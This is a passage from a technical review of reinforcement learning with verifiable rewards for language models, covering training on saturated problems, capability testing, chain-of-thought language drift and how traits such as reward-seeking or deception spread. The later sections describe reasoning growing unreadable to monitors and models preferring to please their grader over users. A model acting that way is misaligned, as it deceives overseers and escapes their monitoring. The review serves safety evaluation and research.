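Chen and colleagues point out that half of the 265 problems were solved at one or more of the six checkpoints, but this is weak evidence of new ability. If the success rate on a problem is always 0.3%, the base model has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and it would then almost certainly solve the problem at one of six later checkpoints even if training changed nothing. Chen and colleagues are right that a falling average can't rule out new ability, but their counts don't establish that there was much of it.

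### Discarding solved problems

The simplest remedy is to stop training on problems that no longer produce a signal. *DAPO* does this batch by batch with a method called dynamic sampling. The model writes 16 responses to each question, and the software drops any group of responses that are all right or all wrong. It draws more questions until it has 512 mixed groups, then updates the model.

Without dynamic sampling, each batch contains fewer useful groups as the model improves, which makes the updates smaller and noisier. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues added dynamic sampling to a Qwen2.5-32B run that already included four other changes to GRPO, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50%. The size of that gain may depend on the other changes.

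Dynamic sampling reduces the number of training steps but needs more responses per step. If three-quarters of the groups are uniform, filling a batch takes about 2,048 questions and 32,768 responses, four times as many as without it. When the researchers added dynamic sampling to a baseline setup, the model still reached the same score sooner because it needed fewer steps. The extra responses added little time, since each step waits for the longest responses anyway.

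Khatri and colleagues tested two filters that use less compute. The first drops uniform groups without replacing them. These groups contribute no gradient, but including them in the batch average dilutes the gradient from the other groups. The second permanently removes a question once the model has answered it correctly at least 90% of the time, on the grounds that an easy question usually stays easy. This also saves the compute needed to generate more responses to it. Each filter raised the ceiling of the fitted training curve. When they later combined their best choices and undid them one at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they got there.

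Filtering out mastered problems can't supply problems that the dataset lacks. When Kim and colleagues trained their model only on the MATH questions it had not yet mastered, its average score rose by 1.1 points, compared with 3.4 points when they trained it on new questions of medium difficulty.

Dynamic sampling also discards a problem's group of answers when all of them are wrong. According to Chen and colleagues, coverage can improve most on these problems.

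### Learning from a group with no successes

Chen and colleagues tested their account with four versions of the training. Each version updated the model only on questions it had solved a set number of times in eight rollouts: zero, one, four or eight. Training only on questions with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on questions with more successes tended to lower it, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

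GRPO gives every response in an all-wrong group an advantage of zero. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving wrong responses a reward of −1 and not subtracting the group's average. One version of their method does subtract a baseline, but that baseline is a running average over many problems, so a wrong response still gets a negative score. In both versions, training on an all-wrong group makes each of its eight responses less probable.

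Lowering the probability of some responses raises the probability of others. Suppose a model tries one wrong approach 90% of the time, another wrong approach 9% of the time, and the right one 1% of the time. If training cuts the first to 60% and the others grow in proportion, the second rises to 36% and the right one to 4%. The chance that a group of eight rollouts contains a success rises from 8% to 28%, even though no rollout has succeeded yet. Once one does, the reward can reinforce the right approach directly.

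The gradient formula for a success rate shows how much an all-wrong group can teach. With S₊ and S₋ again standing for the average scores of right and wrong responses, the scores of all responses average to zero, so making wrong responses less probable moves the model on average by

−S₋ = p(S₊ − S₋)

The average update from an all-wrong group points in the direction that separates right responses from wrong ones, scaled by p, the model's chance of success on the problem. Such a group is therefore informative, but less so as p falls. If p is 1%, each update is mostly noise. If p is zero, the average update is also zero, and the model learns nothing from its failures except by chance or from other problems.

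The model can solve many of the questions in these groups. Even on a problem with a pass@256 of 99%, it has an 87% chance of failing all eight rollouts. Some of the improvement may therefore be ordinary sharpening, in which a solution the model wrote once in several hundred attempts becomes a little more common. More rollouts would identify unsolved problems more reliably. A problem with a 5% success rate has a 66% chance of looking unsolved after eight attempts, but only a 19% chance after 32.

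The test also changed both which problems the model trained on and the direction of the updates. Training on questions with no successes only pushes responses down, while training on questions with eight successes only pushes them up. Pushing responses down spreads probability more widely, which could raise pass@256 regardless of which problems the model trained on. A test that kept the balance of positive and negative updates fixed could separate the two explanations.

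### Gating updates by what they can still add

A developer who trained only on questions with no successes would lose most of the gain in pass@1. Chen and colleagues therefore developed a compromise, Bayesian Boundary Gating. It starts with a prior in which every success rate p is equally likely, and updates that prior after m successes in n rollouts. It then weights each question by the expected value of k(1−p)^(k−1), which measures how much a small increase in p would raise pass@k.

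In their main experiments they set k to 16. Questions with no successes in eight rollouts then had a weight of 6.0, those with one success 2.1, those with two 0.7 and those with three 0.2. Questions with four or more had no influence on the update. The model still had to answer them, because there was no other way to count their successes.

The next table compares gating with ordinary training and two simpler changes. In all four trained versions, correct responses counted only 0.3 times as much as usual, which already protects some coverage.

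| Training | MATH-500, k = 1 | k = 256 | OlympiadBench, k = 1 | k = 256 | Minerva, k = 1 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| 20 epochs | 76.5 | 94.4 | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| Stopping after 5 epochs | 74.0 | 96.6 | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| Skipping questions with 6 or more successes | 73.6 | 96.0 | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
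| Gating | 75.6 | 96.6 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

Gating kept nearly all of the gain in pass@1 and preserved coverage on these three benchmarks, but pass@256 was never more than 0.4 points above the base model's. On AIME 2025, however, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30.

Stopping after five epochs used a quarter of the training and preserved much of the coverage, but lowered pass@1 by 2 to 3 points. With this weighting, the later epochs were still improving accuracy on single attempts, so there is less reason to call them overtraining than in the first run. Skipping mostly solved questions also lowered pass@1, by nearly 4 points on Minerva.

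These figures come from one run per method, with one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set. Scores for the 20-epoch method differ by up to about a point between two of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. Gating also does nothing for problems the model never solves, where curricula and partial credit have worked better.

### Practising recovery from real mistakes

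Kim and colleagues argue that solved problems still contain useful mistakes, and that the model rarely reaches them when it starts from the question. Their method, failure-prefix conditioning, starts the model partway into a mistake:

1. The model answers every training question 128 times. The researchers keep the 2,147 questions that it got right 121 to 127 times, along with one wrong response to each.
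2. They cut each wrong response after 10% of its length, after 20%, and so on up to 90%. The model then continues from each cut 32 times.
3. For each question, they choose the cut from which the model reaches the right answer closest to half the time.
4. They train the model with a variant of GRPO on the question followed by the partial response. The reward still depends only on the final answer, which the model now has to reach from a bad start.

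When the model starts from the question alone, a group of 16 rollouts on one of these problems contains an error between 12% and 59% of the time. When it starts from a cut with a 50% success rate, practically every group contains both correct and incorrect rollouts. The table gives the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks after training on different questions.

| Training questions | Average score |
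|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6 |
| 2,147 saturated questions, ordinary training | 40.7 |
| All 7,500 MATH questions | 40.9 |
| 2,898 unsaturated MATH questions | 41.7 |
| 2,147 new questions of medium difficulty | 44.0 |
| 2,147 saturated questions with failure prefixes | 44.5 |
| Failure prefixes plus the unsaturated questions | 42.3 |

Questions that had barely improved the model before now raised its average by 3.9 points, about as much as an equal number of new questions did. Their small lead over the medium-difficulty questions probably reflects a limit on response length, because the model trained on medium-difficulty questions rose to 44.4% when the researchers allowed 12,000 tokens per response instead of 8,000.

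Adding the unsaturated MATH questions made the result worse. Kim and colleagues suspect that many of these questions soon became saturated too and diluted the rest, but they did not test this.

Where the wrong responses were cut made little difference. Cutting every one in half, without measuring any success rates, gave an average of 44.3%. Finding the failures took 3.3 billion tokens, and choosing the cuts took another 1.9 billion. The researchers estimate that simpler procedures would reduce these to about 0.6 billion and 0.1 billion.

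Training on failure prefixes taught the model to recover from a bad start. Kim and colleagues took 131 MATH500 questions that every model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and gave each model the first 30% of one of its own wrong responses to continue. The original model's success rate fell 12 points, from 50.3% to 38.3%. The model trained on failure prefixes lost only 6.5 points, from 53.4% to 46.9%. The model trained on medium-difficulty questions lost 16.9 points, so getting better at mathematics did not by itself make a model better at recovering.

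The failure-prefix model did worse than the starting model when the researchers gave both the first 30% of a correct response instead. Its success rate rose only to 65.5%, while the starting model's rose to 70.3%. Training only on incorrect starts had apparently made the model too ready to abandon a correct one. Mixing in some correct partial responses might fix this, but Kim and colleagues leave that to future work.

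Performance peaked after 600 steps, and another 600 steps on the same prefixes brought no improvement. The researchers then collected new mistakes from the improved model and trained it for 600 steps on the 2,124 questions that met the same standard. The average rose from 44.5% to 45.0%. This gain is small, and both figures come from the best checkpoint of their round, but it fits the idea that old mistakes stop being useful for training once the model no longer makes them.

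### Writing mistakes on purpose

*Save Your Saturated Data*, from a group at the University of Washington, takes a more direct approach. If a model gets a question right in all eight rollouts, the researchers replace two of them with wrong solutions written by the model. They prompt it to solve the problem as a student with one specific, plausible misconception, to follow that misconception consistently, and not to mention it. With the sample standard deviation the researchers use, the six right responses get an advantage of about +0.54 and the two wrong ones about −1.62.

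The team trained two Qwen3 models on 4,300 MATH questions that the models had answered correctly on all eight attempts. The table shows results on AIME 2025 and the average over eight benchmarks, which also cover general reasoning and instruction following.

| Training | 1.7B, AIME 2025 | 1.7B, average | 4B, AIME 2025 | 4B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.1 | 28.2 | 13.1 | 35.8 |
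| Ordinary GRPO | 9.2 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 38.7 |
| Two deliberately wrong solutions | 14.4 | 31.5 | 25.5 | 41.2 |
| Right solutions with the answer changed | 7.3 | 27.7 | 4.0 | 33.4 |
| Two imaginary scores of zero | 10.5 | 29.2 | 11.9 | 32.9 |

For the smaller model, deliberately wrong solutions raised the AIME 2025 score from 9.2% to 14.4%, and the advantage held in two more runs with different random seeds. For the larger model, the AIME 2025 score fell slightly. The larger model's average score still rose by 2.5 points, but over 90% of that rise came from a science test and two tests of following instructions. Ordinary GRPO had lowered the science score by 7.6 points, so much of the gain on that test came from avoiding this drop.

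The last two rows show that a nonzero advantage isn't enough, and that the model also needs wrong responses that differ from the right ones in a way worth learning. In one control, the researchers took correct solutions and changed only the final answer. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so the update also discouraged the sound reasoning before the answer. In the other, they kept the eight right responses unchanged and added two zeros to the scores before calculating the advantages. This encourages all eight equally, which amounts to imitating the model's own successes, and the average effect of that vanishes as the success rate approaches 100%.

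The mistakes a model makes on request may differ from those it makes by itself. Kim and colleagues used mistakes the model made without being asked to, while the University of Washington team asked the model to make them. Some of the requested mistakes may be so unlikely in normal use that discouraging them changes little.

The method also improved the average by 1.8 to 3.1 points when only some of the training questions were saturated. When the team repeatedly added newly solved questions to the saturated set during training, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 22% to 33% in 80 steps. There was no parallel run that left those questions out, so it isn't clear how much adding them contributed to the gain.

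### Unlikely tokens and better right answers

Changing how the model samples can also produce more failures. In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generate half of each group normally. In the other half, after the opening tokens, the model picks with equal probability among its few most likely next tokens, excluding any below a minimum probability. If the normal half is always right and the other half is right 70% of the time, the whole group is right 85% of the time, so the advantages are no longer zero.

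Liang and colleagues report that this method raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2025 to 41.7%, compared with 26.6% for ordinary GRPO. When the University of Washington team ran the same method on the same model, it reached 10.7%, while GRPO reached 27.4%. Liang and colleagues trained on the whole MATH training set rather than only its saturated questions. The two studies' tests also differed in some other way, because the untrained model scored 82.5% on MATH in one and 67.2% in the other. Until somebody reconciles the two results, the gain that Liang and colleagues report is not a safe basis for choosing the method.

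All of these methods depend on producing wrong answers. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, instead asked whether a model can learn from differences among its correct answers. They ranked these answers, either by having a model judge them in pairs or by average entropy, with lower entropy ranked higher. They then trained the model that produced the answers to prefer the higher-ranked ones.

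On long sums, ranking correct responses by entropy raised pass@1 from 10.6% to 29.3% and pass@8 from 51.5% to 61.8%. Imitating correct responses without ranking them had already raised pass@1 to 19.4%. On GSM8K, the best result with entropy was 71.2%, up from 67.8%. When the model judged its own responses, one version of the training lowered the score to 55.4%, because the model's preferences tended to be the opposite of a stronger judge's. Correct responses do contain a further signal, but using it requires a reliable measure of quality, which automatic answer checking was supposed to make unnecessary.

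### Exhausted, or rarely sampled

When training stalls on solved problems, the model may have learned what it can from them, or it may still make useful mistakes that almost never turn up in a group of 8 or 16 rollouts.

For problems that a model gets right about 95% of the time, the evidence favours the second reading. Kim and colleagues kept the same questions and answer key and changed only where the model started, and the gain rose from 0.1 to 3.9 points. *Save Your Saturated Data* also supports this reading, perhaps unintentionally. Ordinary GRPO doubled the larger model's AIME 2025 score using only questions that the model had answered correctly eight times out of eight, which would be unlikely if the model never got those questions wrong. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time would still be answered correctly all eight times in 43% of cases.

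Still, a failure prefix also changes the task. The model has to recover from an error already on the page, and it may have benefited from practicing that rather than from seeing more failures. The direct test would be to generate enough responses from the original question to collect the rare failures, and train on those. At a success rate of 99%, a group of 16 responses contains an error 15% of the time, while a group of 512 contains one 99% of the time but requires generating 32 times as many responses. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *IsoCompute Playbook* that, with enough compute, increasing the group size up to about 512 kept making a model more reliable on easier problems. But those problems had success rates of 30–60% to begin with, so the result only suggests what might happen on saturated ones.

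The first reading is more plausible for the 2,455 MATH questions that Kim and colleagues' model got right in all 128 attempts. Their method starts from the model's mistakes, so it can't use these questions. The small gain from their second round also suggests that the model makes fewer useful mistakes as it improves.

Under either reading, it is unclear whether the recovered signal builds new ability. Kim and colleagues and the University of Washington team measured average accuracy, not coverage, so their gains could come from sharper use of old ability. If Chen and colleagues are right, extra training on solved problems could even reduce coverage while accuracy rises. Comparing pass@256 before and after failure-prefix training would show whether coverage falls.

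## What the dispute means for testing and monitoring models

Developers and outside evaluators test language models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Some also read models' chains of thought for signs of unwanted plans, which helps only as long as training leaves the chains readable. If RL mainly brings out abilities the model already has, evaluators can find many of them before training by looking hard enough. If RL builds new abilities, evaluators have to keep looking during training.

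### Testing for abilities

On the sharpening view, a model may already have a dangerous ability that it rarely shows. Suppose it succeeds at each of 20 hacking tasks once in 200 attempts on average. An evaluator who allows one attempt per task has a 90% chance of seeing no successes. With 256 attempts per task, the evaluator should expect to see successes on about 14 of the 20. A better prompt may help as much as more attempts, given how much a single opening word raised Olmo's mathematics scores.

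Rare successes matter because further training can make them common. Under Wu and colleagues' formula for ideal sharpening, the same amount of training that raises a 2% success rate to about 50% also raises a 0.5% rate to about 20%. Such training can be cheap. Akgül and colleagues reproduced much of RL's gain in mathematics for about $5, and anyone can train a model whose weights are public. Evaluators therefore have good reason to train such a model a little before testing it.

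The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the danger. Someone attacking a computer system can often see at once whether an attempt worked and try again, so pass@k at large k is a fair measure of that risk. Pass@k overstates the risk when a failed attempt would expose the attacker, or when the user can't tell which of 256 answers is right.

If RL builds new ability, testing the base model isn't enough, however many attempts it gets. In the DELTA experiment, the base model failed every attempt, and the success rate stayed near zero for hundreds of training steps before it rose sharply. A developer who tested the model every few hundred steps could have seen the success rate jump from near zero to near 100% between one test and the next.

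Larger samples would give an earlier warning. At a success rate of 0.1%, a test with ten attempts finds no successes 99% of the time, while the 768 rollouts in one DELTA training step include at least one about 54% of the time. Developers can watch for these rare successes with little extra effort, but they would need separate tests for abilities that the training doesn't directly reward. They should also test checkpoints from the middle of a run, because Chen and colleagues' model could solve more of the previously unsolved problems after two epochs than at the end.

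Even frequent tests of current models cannot show what the next generation will do. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason for the organisation's change of priorities. Apollo used to concentrate on testing models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It now gives priority to studying how trends such as RL on longer tasks shape behaviour.

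### Three theorems about language drift

RLVR scores only the final answer, so the reward doesn't require the reasoning before it to stay readable. That reasoning can drift away from ordinary language, which is called language drift. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, the testing organisation METR found reasoning that contained fragments such as "Ear illusions" and "But forging above", which are of little use to a monitor.

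Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift by comparing the model with human writers. Let P be the distribution of what people would write in response to a prompt x, including both reasoning and answer, and let π be the model. Drift is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

LD(π) = E[ KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

This number is large when the model gives a very low probability to something people would write.

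The proofs assume that people, training data and models all give every possible text some probability, and that texts have a limited length. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. An RLVR run is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and an SFT run is any sequence whose prediction error on the source of its training examples never rises. Under these assumptions, Sullivan and Koller prove that:

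1. RLVR puts no upper limit on drift, whatever model it starts from.
2. SFT does have a finite upper limit, which depends on the starting model and the examples.
3. Any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and the least possible drift grows without bound as the reward approaches its maximum.

To prove that drift under RLVR has no limit, Sullivan and Koller imagine a model that always gives the best answer, but only after writing the text people are least likely to write. Mixing more of this model into the starting model never lowers the reward, while drift grows without limit. The proof assumes a model can pair any reasoning with any answer. Real models often need their reasoning to reach the answer, which restricts what they can write. When Sullivan and Koller tested this by replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning from another problem, the probability of its original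 answer fell by an average of 0.69 in one RLVR-trained Llama model.

The limit for SFT is finite but may be too large to be useful. It grows with the largest ratio between the probability people give a text and the probability the training distribution gives it. If people gave each token of some 1,000-token text twice the probability that the training distribution does, that ratio would be 2^1000, about 10^301. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular SFT run may drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

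### Whether readable reasoning costs performance

Sullivan and Koller take the result about caps to suggest that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance on frontier tasks. The proof doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It relies on the best possible model never giving a wrong answer. People sometimes give wrong answers, so the model assigns zero probability to something people write, and its drift is infinite even if every sentence it produces is clear.

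Suppose people solve a problem half the time. A model writes exactly as they do, both when it is right and when it is wrong, but it is right with probability a. Its drift is

½ ln( ½ / a ) + ½ ln( ½ / (1 − a) )

This comes to 0.51 at 90% accuracy, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. A second model that writes gibberish half the time and otherwise writes just as people do has a drift of at most ln 2, or 0.69. By this measure, the perfectly readable model with 99% accuracy has drifted more than twice as far as the one that writes gibberish.

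Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can produce the drift in their proof, and they think such drift should still count. They argue that typical human reasoning leads to wrong answers on a task that people mostly fail, so a model that kept writing such reasoning but gave right answers would have to be using the words with a different meaning. That is true of such a model, but another model could write correct reasoning that people seldom think of. For example, a mathematician may easily follow a new proof that is very unlike what most people would write.

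The theorems also don't show how much drift a practical improvement needs, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge. In the example above, each tenfold reduction in errors adds only about 1.15 to the drift, and developers don't need a model that is never wrong.

There is little experimental evidence on the trade-off. DeepSeek found that rewarding R1 for keeping to one language made its reasoning more readable but lowered its performance. By contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a study in which rewarding accuracy alone reduced a small model's consistency in the intended language to zero, and adding a reward for consistency restored it without lowering accuracy. Both cases concern the choice of language, and Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing languages counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too.

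A 2025 study by Jose, which Sullivan and Koller cite, found that frontier models did considerably worse without the illegible parts of their reasoning. The models were evidently using those parts, but they might have learned to reason just as well in plain language. To find out, researchers could train copies of a model with increasingly strong rewards for readability and compare their accuracy. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested their result about caps experimentally.

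### When drift appears in practice

The same researchers suggest that drift is a side effect of learning new behaviour. When a base model can already solve a task, RL tends to find a solution close to what the model already does, so its language should change little. A model that has to discover a new behaviour may also pick up new ways of writing. If so, chains of thought would become hardest to monitor on the tasks where RL adds the most ability.

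To test this, they trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using either DAPO or SFT on written solutions, with five runs for each combination of model and method. They then cut each model's reasoning at ten points, from 0% to 90% of the way through, and asked three small instruction-tuned models to guess the answer it was leading to without seeing the question. In a second test, the other four runs of the same model and training method did the guessing.

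The base models tended to answer the question and then invent new ones, so only their last answer counted. Sullivan and Koller also recorded how often the first of several answers was right, to see how much a model could gain just by learning to stop after its first answer. The legibility columns compare checkpoints with similar accuracy, and a negative number means the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow than the SFT reasoning.

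| Model | Base, first answer | Base, last answer | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility to other models | Legibility to sister runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Learning to stop would account for about two-thirds of Qwen's gain, and Qwen's reasoning was as easy to follow after RLVR as after SFT. Llama and Gemma had much less to gain from learning to stop, and their reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR. For both, models from separate RLVR runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning than models from separate SFT runs were, which suggests that each RLVR run changed the reasoning in a different way. A monitor trained on the same data as the model it monitors might therefore still misinterpret that model's reasoning.

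These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that Llama and Gemma learned anything new in the sense that matters here. Sullivan and Koller did not measure pass@k. Llama's two base figures add up to 8%, and on a problem with an 8% success rate, a group of 64 rollouts contains a success more than 99% of the time. Ordinary sharpening could easily have tripled Llama's accuracy. Qwen is the only example of a base model that already had the ability, and it differs from the other two models in many other ways.

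The comparison also leaves out the untrained models. SFT taught the models to imitate solutions written for people, so the gap could exist because SFT made their reasoning clearer, not because RLVR made it more obscure. The published examples are mild. Where the SFT version of Llama went straight to multiplying customers by DVDs, the RLVR version first wrote "The number of customers he has on Tuesday is 8." This is plain English, but it delays the calculation, so the answer is harder to guess from a partial text. In another example, the RLVR model called the price of grooming a dog "the cost of the dog". Sullivan and Koller see a shift in meaning, but it could also be an ordinary mistake by a weak model.

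Drift can occur without a new task to learn, as the unintelligible text in Wang, Yang and colleagues' single-problem experiment shows. Long training on solved problems may therefore also make reasoning harder to monitor, although the drift in that experiment did not spread to test problems.

### Why some traits spread during training

Monitoring also has to account for changes in a model's behavior, such as a growing tendency to deceive. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during RL. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures behind these changes. The framework is meant to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause, and to let researchers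 test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The team checked it empirically across RL pipelines and models.

A much simpler calculation, separate from that framework, shows what such a pressure might look like. Let t be the share of responses that have some trait. Suppose that each update changes a response's probability in proportion to its advantage, and that nothing carries over from one response to another. Then

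change in t ∝ t(1 − t)(A₁ − A₀)

where A₁ is the average advantage of responses with the trait and A₀ that of responses without it. The trait spreads if responses that have it score better on average, even if it did nothing to earn the score. A verbal habit could spread, for instance, just because it often accompanies careful checking.

Being rare gives a trait only limited protection against this. If the gap A₁ − A₀ stays constant, a trait that starts in 0.01% of responses takes only twice as long to reach half of them as one that starts in 1%. By the sharpening argument, a trait that starts at exactly zero never appears, but shared weights weaken that argument for traits as they do for abilities.

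Several other accounts start from traits the model already has. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores how a model's starting point affects RL, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to earn reward. Reward-seeking that is very rare before training can dominate afterwards if the RL is diverse enough.

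Tracking how often a trait occurs doesn't show whether RL selected it or created it. A trait that never appears in 1,000 responses before training could still have a true rate as high as 0.3%. Evaluators who expect RL to select existing traits should therefore sample the model heavily before RL begins, while those who expect it to create new ones need to repeat the same test at several checkpoints.

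Apollo Research and OpenAI ran a repeated test of this kind for reward-seeking. Researchers take checkpoints with different amounts of RLVR and use synthetic documents to teach each one what its grader likes and what another authority, such as its users or the law, likes. They then measure whom the model prefers to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result in Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but the effect did not appear. That is reassuring about Olmo, but one negative result is weak evidence about models with longer or more varied training.
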